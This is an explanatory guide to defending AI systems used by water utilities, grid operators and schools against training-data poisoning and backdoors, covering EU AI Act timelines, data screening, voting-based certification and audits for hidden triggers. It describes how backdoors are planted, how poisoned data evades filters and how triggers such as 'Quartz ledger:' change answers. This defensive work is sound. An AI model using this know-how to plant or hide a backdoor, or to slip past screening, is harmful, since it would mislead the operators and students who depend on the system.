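Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses data poisoning directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or the pre-trained components that developers build on. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not apply yet.

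The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products, according to Pinsent Masons. The stand-alone group includes critical infrastructure and access to education (*EU AI Omnibus*), and Euronews (2025) gives the evaluation of school exams as another example.

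Only some products in those sectors will count as high-risk. For utilities, the Act covers AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that prevents dangerous pressure probably meets that definition, but one that only predicts when a pump will wear out may not. In education, the Act covers systems that decide admissions or evaluate what students have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. A tutor that uses knowledge tracing to choose each student's next lesson is probably covered, but a chatbot that explains algebra on request may not be.

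The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, its term for most foundation models, to give documentation to companies that build on their models and to publish a summary of the training content. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers, was due to gain its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the July changes did not move that date. A buyer can therefore ask a vendor for the summary now. The summary describes the main sources of the data but can't show whether somebody tampered with a particular page.

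### A water utility buys maintenance software

A utility with 60 pumps might have about six failures a year. Five years of its records would contain only about 30 failures, which is probably too few to train a good model. A vendor might offer the utility a model trained on the combined records of 40 utilities.

Even if all 40 contributors supplied equal shares of the data, 2.5% each, one of them may have supplied half the records for a pump model the utility owns, if only two contributors have that model. An intruder in that contributor's maintenance database could have marked failing pumps as healthy. The utility should therefore ask what share the largest contributor supplied, both for the whole dataset and for each pump model the utility owns.

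The vendor will also adjust the model to the utility's own archive. Before handing the archive over, staff can compare the recorded failures with repair orders and invoices for replacement pumps. The invoices are especially useful because they are usually in the finance system, which an intruder in the maintenance database may not be able to reach. Staff should then hash and sign the checked archive so the vendor can confirm it received the right version.

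Performance targets alone won't protect a utility from tampered training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a generator maintenance system with goals of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Software with a planted fault that made it ignore one important pump could still predict the other five failures in a typical year and meet both goals. The contract also needs a term about the data. For example, the vendor could promise to tell the utility within a week of losing trust in a contributor's records, and to supply a model retrained without them.

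The agencies also advise operators to consider, before buying AI, whether an established technology would meet the need. A fixed vibration alarm has no training data to poison. It will probably give less warning than a good predictive model, so the utility may want to keep the alarm and buy the software as well.

### A school district buys a tutor

The district's choice is harder because the vendor built its tutor on another company's language model. The model runs on that company's computers, and the vendor fine-tuned it on 8,000 sample lessons written by 12 contractors.

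The vendor can answer for those lessons. The contractors wrote an average of 667 lessons each, more than seven times the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The district should ask whether someone else reviewed each contractor's work, and how. A reviewer who reads lessons in random order may miss an odd phrase that appears in a tenth of one contractor's lessons, but reading that contractor's lessons together makes the repetition easier to notice.

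The district can't check the pretraining data, but it can limit later changes through the contract. The vendor could agree to name the exact version of the model, give 30 days' notice before replacing it, and not train on students' conversations without the district's permission. If the vendor trained on conversations from all its customers, students in other districts could influence the tutor too. The contract should also let the district switch off open conversation while keeping the prepared exercises and the textbook.

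An open model such as Apertus would let the district check more. A hosting company could run a fixed copy, and the district's technicians could verify its hash. They could also type the published trigger and see whether the tutor answers in German. But the district would have to pay for hosting and might get a weaker tutor. The published documentation also covers only the poisoned samples that the developers know about.

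One district will rarely persuade a large developer to change its terms. A state purchasing office that buys for several hundred districts has more influence, and it can employ someone who understands the developer's answers.

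## Screening the data and training so that a few bad records matter less

An operator that trains or fine-tunes its own model can inspect the records before training. Hashes and signatures show only that the records haven't changed since someone approved them, so someone still has to look for false ones. Most checks discard some good data, and they are most likely to discard rare but real cases, such as a severe storm or a student with an unusual record.

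### Impossible values and repeated records

The easiest check is to look for values that can't be true. *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting using Time-Frequency Representations* (2026) describes hourly heat records that included negative consumption. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the researchers replaced any sunlight reading above 1.5 kilowatts per square metre, which is more sunlight than reaches the top of the atmosphere. Limits like these remove almost no good data, but an attacker who knows the limits can keep tampered values within them.

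School data has fewer hard limits to check against. The most damaging careless answers that Liu and colleagues simulated took one second each, so rejecting answers faster than two seconds would have removed them all. But a quick child may answer 3 + 4 in that time, so the limit has to depend on the question.

Flagging suspicious but possible records is better than deleting them. The household study flagged days when a home used less than 1 kilowatt-hour as probable power cuts, but kept them because removing them would have made the test easier than real use.

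The next step is to remove duplicates. An attacker can submit one effective poisoned record a hundred times, and each copy adds to its influence on training. The NSA guidance recommends also removing near-duplicates, which differ only in details such as formatting or abbreviations. But removing duplicates can distort honest data. Hundreds of students may give the same correct answer to a quiz question, and a tutoring model's training data needs to reflect how many did. The operator should therefore treat two records as duplicates only if they also share a source and a time.

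Repeated values can also reveal a broken or hijacked sensor. *R²Energy* (2026), a public dataset for testing forecasts of wind and solar power, flagged any output that stayed exactly the same for more than 24 hours, which usually means a stuck sensor. It can also mean that a wind farm was shut for repairs, so the maintenance log should show which explanation is right.

Removing duplicates won't catch a class of students who put the same odd phrase into forty different essays. Comparing phrase counts between classes might, if the phrase is common in one class and absent from the others.

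### Storms and unusual students

Outlier detection removes records that lie far from the rest. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, gives the reasoning: a poisoned record must differ from the other records, or it would have no effect on training. A common rule removes any value more than three standard deviations from the average. (The standard deviation measures how widely values usually spread.)

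The *R²Energy* compilers used this rule to flag errors, but in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) used nearly the same rule to find real storms. For each US county, they marked the days when power outages exceeded the yearly moving average by three standard deviations. They then kept the days when at least 40 counties were marked. The rule marked 56 counties for Hurricane Florence and 175 for Hurricane Michael. A utility that used it to clean outage records would delete real hurricane data.

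The rule does less harm to wind power data, because a wind farm's output can't exceed its capacity. If output averages 30% of capacity with a standard deviation of 25 points, the upper limit is 105%, and the rule removes only impossible values.

Screening can remove important data even when it discards very few records. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) trained a model on 43,824 hours of Texas electricity demand, including Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Five days of such a storm make up 120 hours, or 0.27% of the data. A filter that discards 0.3% of the records could therefore remove the whole storm, leaving the model with no example of the conditions in which a good forecast matters most to the grid.

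The same filter could also miss real tampering. Suppose demand averages 10,000 MW with a standard deviation of 2,000 MW. An attacker who lowers the recorded demand for an average hour by 20% moves it one standard deviation from the mean, well inside the filter's limit of three.

Better filters compare each value with what was normal at the time. The heat study found larger outliers in winter than in summer, which made simple thresholds ineffective, so it removed the trend and seasonal pattern before looking for outliers. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) compares each hour with the median of the surrounding week, which is meant to remove metering errors and keep real extremes.

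Comparing neighbouring sensors also helps, because a real disturbance usually affects many of them. *Online Detection of Low-Quality Synchrophasor Data Considering Frequency Similarity* (2020) tested this on instruments that take precisely timed measurements across a power grid. The method raised no alarm during a real frequency disturbance. When the researchers inserted false data into four signals at once, it found all four, while a standard outlier detector found one.

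Student records cannot be checked against a neighbouring sensor. For example, a college might have 4,900 full-time students who take about five courses each, with a standard deviation of half a course, and 100 part-time students who take two. The average across all students would be 4.94 courses and the standard deviation about 0.65, so the part-time students would be about four and a half standard deviations below the average. The three-deviation rule would delete all their records. A dropout model trained on the remaining records would have no examples of part-time students, but the college would probably still use it to make predictions for them.

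*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes looking for abnormal records within each subgroup instead. A part-time student taking two courses is then compared with other part-time students, for whom that is normal. However, a small group is easier to corrupt. Ten false records are 0.2% of this college's data but nearly 10% of its part-time group, which is enough to shift what counts as normal there.

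### Attackers who know the filter

Operators usually have to calculate a filter's limits from data that may already contain poisoned records. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) warns that an attacker can choose those records to shift the limits. One of its example filters measures each record's distance from the centre of its class and removes the most distant 30% of the data, which is more than most operators could give up. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) included evading the filter in the calculation that produces the poisoned records. It studied five kinds of filter, including one that discards records that an initial model fits badly.

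*The Target Betrays the Trigger* presents SafeTime, which defends forecasting models by looking for the false values that a backdoor teaches the model to predict. The attacker can't easily leave these out, because the model learns the false forecast only if similar values repeatedly follow the trigger in the training data. SafeTime searches each sensor's record for a shape that recurs at unusual moments more often than at the same time on other days. It then replaces the values that the model would have learned to predict for that sensor with estimates calculated from the other sensors. The operator doesn't need any data known to be clean.

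In tests with four published attacks on traffic, weather and electricity data, SafeTime found 99.8% of the tampered series. For one of these attacks, it cut the trigger's average effect on the attack success rate from 64 percentage points to about one. It also found 351 of 352 tampered series when the attacker could run the whole defence on each poisoned dataset before choosing which to use.

In a dataset of 358 traffic sensors, SafeTime found all 107 that one attack had altered and flagged no others. In a weather dataset with 21 series, it found all six altered series but also flagged nine of the 15 clean ones. Replacing a flagged series would erase any real event that only that sensor recorded. The method assumes that the attacker has altered a minority of the sensors and that their values can be predicted from the others, which is more likely on a regional grid than at a small waterworks.

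*TimeGuard* (2026) defends the same kind of model during training by selecting reliable data for each sensor separately. In tests with two attacks, the model's error on clean data rose by at most 10%. SafeTime's developers report that their method had lower attack success and lower error on clean data than TimeGuard.

### Filtering text with a language model

Emails, essays and sample lessons can't be checked against physical limits, so developers increasingly ask a language model to read each example and remove suspicious ones. This works well on conspicuous attacks. *Phantom Transfer* tested such a filter on a backdoor that relied on an invented trigger word, and the filter removed every poisoned example. Counting unusual words also removed every poisoned example, without removing any clean ones.

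Another attack used poisoned examples about Israeli dishes. The word count found none of them, even when the researchers tailored it to the attack. The language model, which can judge meaning as well as vocabulary, found all of them when given a description of the attack.

On a clean dataset, the language model wrongly removed 7.8% of the examples, and the word count wrongly removed 3.6%. At 7.8%, a college with 5,000 advising emails would lose 390 of them. These would probably not be a random sample, because a filter that looks for harmful content may remove messages about harassment or self-harm, which an advising assistant most needs to handle well. A person should read what the filter removes before the college deletes it. An attacker could also put instructions to the filter in an example, as students can with automated graders.

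### An attack that filters could not remove

The main experiments in *Phantom Transfer* (published in February 2026, revised in October) used fine-tuning data that made a model favour a chosen subject. The paper tested 11 defences that act on the data, including filters whose instructions described the attack exactly and a defence in which another model paraphrased every example. The table shows the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning.

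| Subject favoured | No defence | Language-model filter with a description of the attack | Every example paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Neither the word counts nor the language-model filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The researchers also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples about the same four subjects, an advantage no defender would have. In tests on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, filtering with this classifier stopped only the attack that favoured Stalin.

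Paraphrasing helped the most, but not reliably. It cut the Stalin attack's success rate from 33% to 8%, but the United Kingdom attack's success rate in GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 36% to 52%. Paraphrasing would also damage some untampered data. If a college paraphrased its essay archive before training a grader, it would lose the students' own style and errors, which are part of what the grader has to judge.

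These results are less alarming than they look, because in most of the datasets every record was poisoned. Four of the defences search for records that differ from the majority, so it is unfair to test them on data with no clean majority. The failure of the language-model filters is stronger evidence, because they assess each example separately.

The researchers also built a version of the attack with a trigger, which survived both language-model filtering and paraphrasing. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned. They tested only data in which short answers are desirable, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. The attack's strength was also hard to predict. It made models favour many of 30 public figures more, but by very different amounts.

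The success of the *Phantom Transfer* attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested needed a nearly fixed number. The two results are compatible. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so each clean example probably pulls the model back towards its usual answers. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they probably don't weaken a backdoor in the same way. The signal in each *Phantom Transfer* example is also faint, so the attacker needs many of them.

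The NSA guidance advises adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned samples, which suits an attack like *Phantom Transfer* but is unreliable against a backdoor. It suggests making the extra data by slightly varying existing records, but this could backfire because varying an unnoticed poisoned record produces more poisoned records.

An attacker with few examples usually has to make each one teach something distinctive, which a filter can detect. An attacker who hides the signal needs a large share of the dataset, and limiting how much each contributor supplies can prevent that. In the school district's purchase, one dishonest contractor out of 12 could supply enough examples for a backdoor but only about 8% of the data. A district whose vendor got all its lessons from one source would not have that protection. No one has proved that an attack can't be both small and invisible. A trigger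 that occurs naturally, such as the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would be harder to spot than an invented word.

### Letting many models vote

Instead of finding the bad records, an operator can train in a way that limits their effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It has four steps:

1. Calculate a number from the contents of each record, and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
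2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every model the new case and let each vote for an answer.
4. Choose the answer with the most votes.

The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing one record changes only one part and at most one vote. Let n₁ be the votes for the winning answer and n₂ the votes for a rival. Let t be 0 if a tie between them goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the rival. The prediction withstands

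r = ⌊ (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

added or removed records, where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than one rival, r is the smallest of the results.

Suppose a water utility trains 50 models to decide whether a pump needs repair, and they vote 38 to 12 for repair. The gap is 26 votes, and each poisoned record can narrow it by two, by taking a vote from the winner and giving it to the rival. After 13 poisoned records, the vote would be 25 to 25. If ties go to the leading answer, the prediction withstands 13 poisoned records:

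(38 − 12 − 0) / 2 = 13

If ties go to the rival, it withstands 12:

(38 − 12 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, rounded down to 12

Changing an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, because the changed record may be assigned to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only six edited records, under either tie rule. If the attacker can change only labels, the utility can assign records to parts without using the label, so each false label affects only one vote.

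The guarantee holds even if the data already contains poisoned records, as long as there are no more than r of them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. But the guarantee applies to each prediction separately, and a vote of 26 to 24 withstands one poisoned record at best. It also ensures only that the answer would not change, and the answer may still be wrong.

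Voting has a less obvious drawback for rare events. If 13 poisoned records can't change a prediction, neither can 13 genuine ones. Ten archived examples of an unusual pump fault may be all the evidence a utility has, and they can fail to change the result of the vote.

### Why the vote suits small classifiers

Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate, but voting recovers some of that loss. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for two standard image collections. The last column gives the number of records that could be added or removed with the vote still classifying at least half the test pictures correctly.

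| Training data | Parts | Pictures per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

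The vote stayed accurate on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. Photographs are harder to learn, and splitting them further made both accuracy and the guarantee worse. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this limit applies to every defence. It conjectures that the number of poisoned records a method can tolerate is roughly the dataset's size divided by the number of clean records needed to learn the task. If this is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence.

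For a utility or college, the number of rare cases matters more than the total number of records. A waterworks with 30 pump failures on file can't divide them among 50 models, because at least 20 of the models would have no failures to learn from. Pooling the records of 40 such utilities would give each model about 24 failures. A college with records of 200 dropouts would have four per model, which is probably too few.

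A vendor with pooled data could also assign records by contributor. If all of one utility's records go into the same part, a dishonest utility can change only one vote, however many false records it sends. A vote of 38 to 12 would then withstand 12 or 13 dishonest utilities. A university could likewise group its graded essays by class, so that a class that agreed on a trigger phrase would control only one of the many models.

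Training 50 small models is practical, though pretraining a large language model 50 times would be prohibitively expensive. Fifty copies of the slowest water-plant detector that Ozbek and colleagues tested would take under four hours to train, even if each used the full dataset.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to fine-tuning, which takes less computation than training from scratch. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model on each part to choose which software tool an agent should use. The copies then voted. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change which tool won the vote. That is well above the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor.

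The 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran all 500 in turn. Running them in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware.

Choosing a tool resembles classification because there is a fixed list of answers. Free text is harder, since two models may express the same idea in different words and split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker also tested 20 models that voted on each token of a reply. With nine poisoned examples, simple voting could guarantee the first token for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A voting rule from *Run-Off Election* (2023), in which the models choose again between the two leading answers, raised this to between 42% and 62%. Both results cover only the first token, and a tutor's explanation may run to hundreds.

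The vote did better in practice than its guarantee. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data with a known attack, it succeeded at most 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% against the vote of 20 models. That result is weak evidence about an attack like *Phantom Transfer*, which could poison every part of the data at once. All 20 models also start from the same foundation model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in all of them.

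### Guarantees that need fewer models

The original guarantee is often too pessimistic because it assumes that a single poisoned record can change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many false labels each model can withstand, then combine the results. On the photographs, a vote of ten models withstood a median of 219 false labels, while 1,000 models of the same type withstood 173. Levine and Feizi had reached 392 with 1,000 models of another type, but using ten models instead of 1,000 lets an operator keep a hundred times as much data in each part.

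The improved method covers only false labels, so it would not help against a sensor that sends false readings. Its calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real ones only approximate. Even so, it weakens the case for dividing data into hundreds of parts, because in several of the experiments one model trained on all the data had a stronger guarantee than the vote.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) is an example of work on guarantees that don't rely on voting. One such method tracks how far an attacker could push the model's parameters, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that its estimates can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) notes that most such guarantees for neural networks are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a safe model. Exact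 calculations avoid this but take much longer. One earlier exact method was practical only for a few hundred training records, which is too few for most uses but might be enough for a small waterworks or college.

### Which operators can rely on screening

A grid operator is in the best position to use these defenses. It has measurements of the same events from meters, power stations and weather services, so an attacker would have to falsify several of them consistently. Its forecasting models are also small enough to retrain often. Screening should catch crude tampering and many backdoors, if staff check flagged storm data against the weather records before deleting it.

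A small waterworks has too little data for most statistical methods, but people can check its records by hand. In a day, two people could compare 30 recorded pump failures with the repair orders. They should also check a sample of the pumps recorded as healthy, since an attacker may have hidden failures among them.

Screening is much weaker for a plant that retrains its anomaly detector on live readings. In the tank attack, the detector screens its own training data, and the attacker keeps every false reading below its threshold. Comparing new readings with a protected archive from a year ago would reveal the accumulated change. It would also flag changes from worn pumps and new equipment, so engineers would have to explain each difference.

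A university that trains an AI grader on its own essays can count phrases, group the essays by class and have teachers re-mark a sample. These steps should stop one student, and probably one class, from poisoning the data. They will not stop an insider who can edit the whole archive, because that person can put poisoned records into every group.

A college that fine-tunes a language model can expect filters to remove obvious triggers, but not a subtle bias spread through the dataset. The college should therefore rely more on limiting how much data any one person or supplier contributes. A school that buys a finished AI tutor can't screen the training data, so it can only examine the model's behaviour.

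## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Organisations usually test how well a model does its ordinary work before accepting it. As with the essay grader described earlier, this test misses a backdoor unless the test data happens to contain the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in which a language model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The trained model answers Lima when a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, but it answers Quito if the question starts with the phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary questions is about 88%, the same as without the backdoor. A tester would have to guess the phrase, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400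 million two-word phrases.

Letting the model write freely reveals little more. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model generated without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have set off the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with a second model's ranked that passage second, so a comparison model can help a great deal.

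### What a tester has to work with

The possible tests depend on how much of the system the tester can reach.

| What the tester has | Tests it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Ordinary test cases, direct questions, attempts to make it break its rules | A school with a bought tutor; a utility with an online assistant |
| Answers and word probabilities from the model and its original version | Comparison of the two, task by task | A college that fine-tuned a model; some vendors |
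| The parameters | Searches for triggers and for oddities in the parameters | Anyone who runs an open model; a utility with its own forecasting model |
| The parameters and a clean model of the same design | Comparison of how the two models work and learn | Few organisations, except for small models |
| The training data | Screening, and retraining without suspect records | An organisation that trained the model itself |

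The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on such tests in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models for which the tester has reference models, but is much weaker on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from an unwanted behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and the report calls large language models an unsolved problem.

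A utility that trains its own predictive model is therefore well placed to test it, because it has the parameters and the data and can train comparison models. Small models can train in minutes, so the utility could train one copy for each pumping station, leaving out that station's records. If leaving out one station changes the predictions for a single pump at another station, engineers should read the omitted records. This won't work if the attacker has altered the records of every station.

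When a school tests an AI tutor it has bought, the vendor's instructions and filters affect the answers and may hide a problem in the model.

### Searching for the trigger

*ToxScreen*, a benchmark that Hughes, Xing and colleagues released in July 2026, tested whether someone with a language model's parameters could find its trigger. They fine-tuned about 800 backdoored versions of six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained clean versions for comparison. The backdoors made a model obey harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone or disparage a particular person. The triggers included the single token "pls" and a style of slang.

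The tester in this study knew which behaviour to look for but did not have the training data, the trigger or a clean comparison model. Three of the methods were gradient-based searches, which start with a short string, calculate which replacement tokens would make the unwanted behaviour more likely, keep the best one and repeat. None of the three recovered the planted trigger, because such a search stops at any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model break its rules without using a backdoor.

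A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. That comes to about 3.6 million prompts per model:

24,000 × 150 = 3,600,000

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. For one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked first with a success rate of 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens also changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking did little to set it apart from them. In an OLMo model, 22 other tokens scored higher than the trigger.

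The more serious limitation is that the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates, and they inserted it at the position used in training. A real tester knows neither. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a particular trigger. Trying the whole vocabulary would take about 19 million prompts, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. But if the trigger is two tokens long, there are about 16 billion pairs to try:

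128,000² ≈ 16,400,000,000

Testing every pair with 150 prompts each would take about 2.5 trillion prompts. The experiment shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but finding the trigger in the first place is much harder.

A tester may sometimes find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues attached a backdoor to phrases about Joe Biden, but phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried other politicians' names would have found it.

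### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also found a way to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. They measured how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing a request depended on the input and the parameters together. Calling that measure σ₁, they compared its value with and without each candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

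A planted trigger seems to bypass the model's refusal mechanism, so the ratio falls. When the researchers kept only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less and a success rate of at least 30%, they removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Calculating the ratio requires access to the model's parameters and some expertise, so a school would have to hire someone to do it.

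Unusual susceptibility to jailbreaks is a warning sign of tampering that even a school can test for. In the poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time, probably because training a model to comply with some harmful requests weakens its refusals in general. A tester can measure this susceptibility without knowing the trigger, by adding random words to a standard set of harmful requests and counting how often the model complies.

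The result is useful only when compared with a baseline, because a clean model with poor safety training will also stop refusing easily. A college that fine-tuned a model can run the same requests on the original as a baseline. The test is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor unrelated to refusals, such as one that changes essay marks.

Benchmark scores may also hint at a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in models, most scores hardly changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. It fell in models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals and rose in those with a backdoor that changed the tone or disparaged a person. A buyer without a clean version for comparison would probably mistake the rise for an improvement.

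Searching for tokens does not work when the trigger is a topic. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors made models negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the question. On the largest model, the backdoor succeeded in every test about him and did not affect answers on other topics. A tester would find it quickly by asking about Musk, but would first need a reason to suspect he was the target.

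### Looking for text the model has memorised

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, including the poisoned parts. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner uses this to search for triggers without the tester having to supply one. It gets the model to generate text under many different settings, collects strings that recur and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

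*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Microsoft's results with a backdoor scanner. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It was also tested on six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

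In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea later ran the released scanner on other models. The scanner flagged two of four models with an ordinary trigger. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 texts the scanner generated. It flagged none of the 18 models poisoned to insert a name or sentence whenever they did a certain task, such as writing verse. It extracted pieces of the planted text from all 18, but these models had no trigger for it to reconstruct.

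### Asking the model about itself

The simplest audit is to ask the model questions, which takes no technical expertise. *Phantom Transfer* tested this on models that its attack had made favour Ronald Reagan. It asked them four questions, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything in the answers seemed odd.

It flagged the poisoned models in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. It was much better at detecting a problem than at identifying what the problem was. The judge's explanation mentioned Reagan 40% of the time for the poisoned GPT-4.1, and never for two of the other three models.

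The questions worked far less well on versions with a backdoor, which favoured Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan. The alarm rate was 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and zero for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. Gemma-3 was the exception at 80%, but the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any of the models.

*Phantom Transfer* also tried Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another over several turns and a third scores the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model scored 6.4. The only control was a clean Gemma-3, so some of the differences for the GPT and OLMo models may not be due to poisoning.

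A school should still ask such questions, since doing so takes very little effort. It should also ask a second, unrelated AI tutor the same questions to see which odd answers are common to chatbots in general.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

A college that fine-tunes an open model can keep the original and compare the two models' answers, which is more useful than a list of questions. Suppose someone has poisoned the advising emails used for fine-tuning so that every answer about student loans recommends one lender. There is no trigger phrase, and the recommendation may look like ordinary advice, but the original model would rarely mention that lender.

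Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a two-stage audit that needs only the responses and word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models. The first stage gives both models prompts from 141 tasks, measures how much their next-token predictions differ, and selects the three tasks with the largest differences. The second stage collects 90 responses per selected task from each model and looks for words or phrases that the original never uses. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

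The researchers tested the audit on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each had trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit reported the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. In many of the failures, the attack had barely worked. Of the 53 Llama models that inserted the planted text at least 60% of the time, the audit caught 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

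Both stages are necessary. When the researchers skipped the first stage and examined all 141 tasks, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary fine-tuning also teaches a model new phrases. Access to the parameters did not help unless the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models.

The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit cleared 100 of the 108 Llama models. Rewording the instructions cut the number of correct reports from 55 to 34. A college should therefore build its list from questions its students ask and include subjects that someone could profit from, such as loans, housing and textbooks. An attacker could still avoid detection by alternating between several names for the same thing in the planted text, so that no single phrase reaches 60%.

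Another way to compare two models is to see how readily they learn something bad. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, propose that a model with one backdoor is easier to give another. The tester prepares a harmless test backdoor and measures each model's initial error on it. The suspect model fails if its error is lower than the clean model's by more than a set threshold τ:

error of clean model − error of suspect model > τ

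Rachapudi and colleagues call their approach knowledge-free because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger or its effect. The tester still needs the tested model's parameters and a clean model for comparison, and a buyer with an equally good clean model might use that instead.

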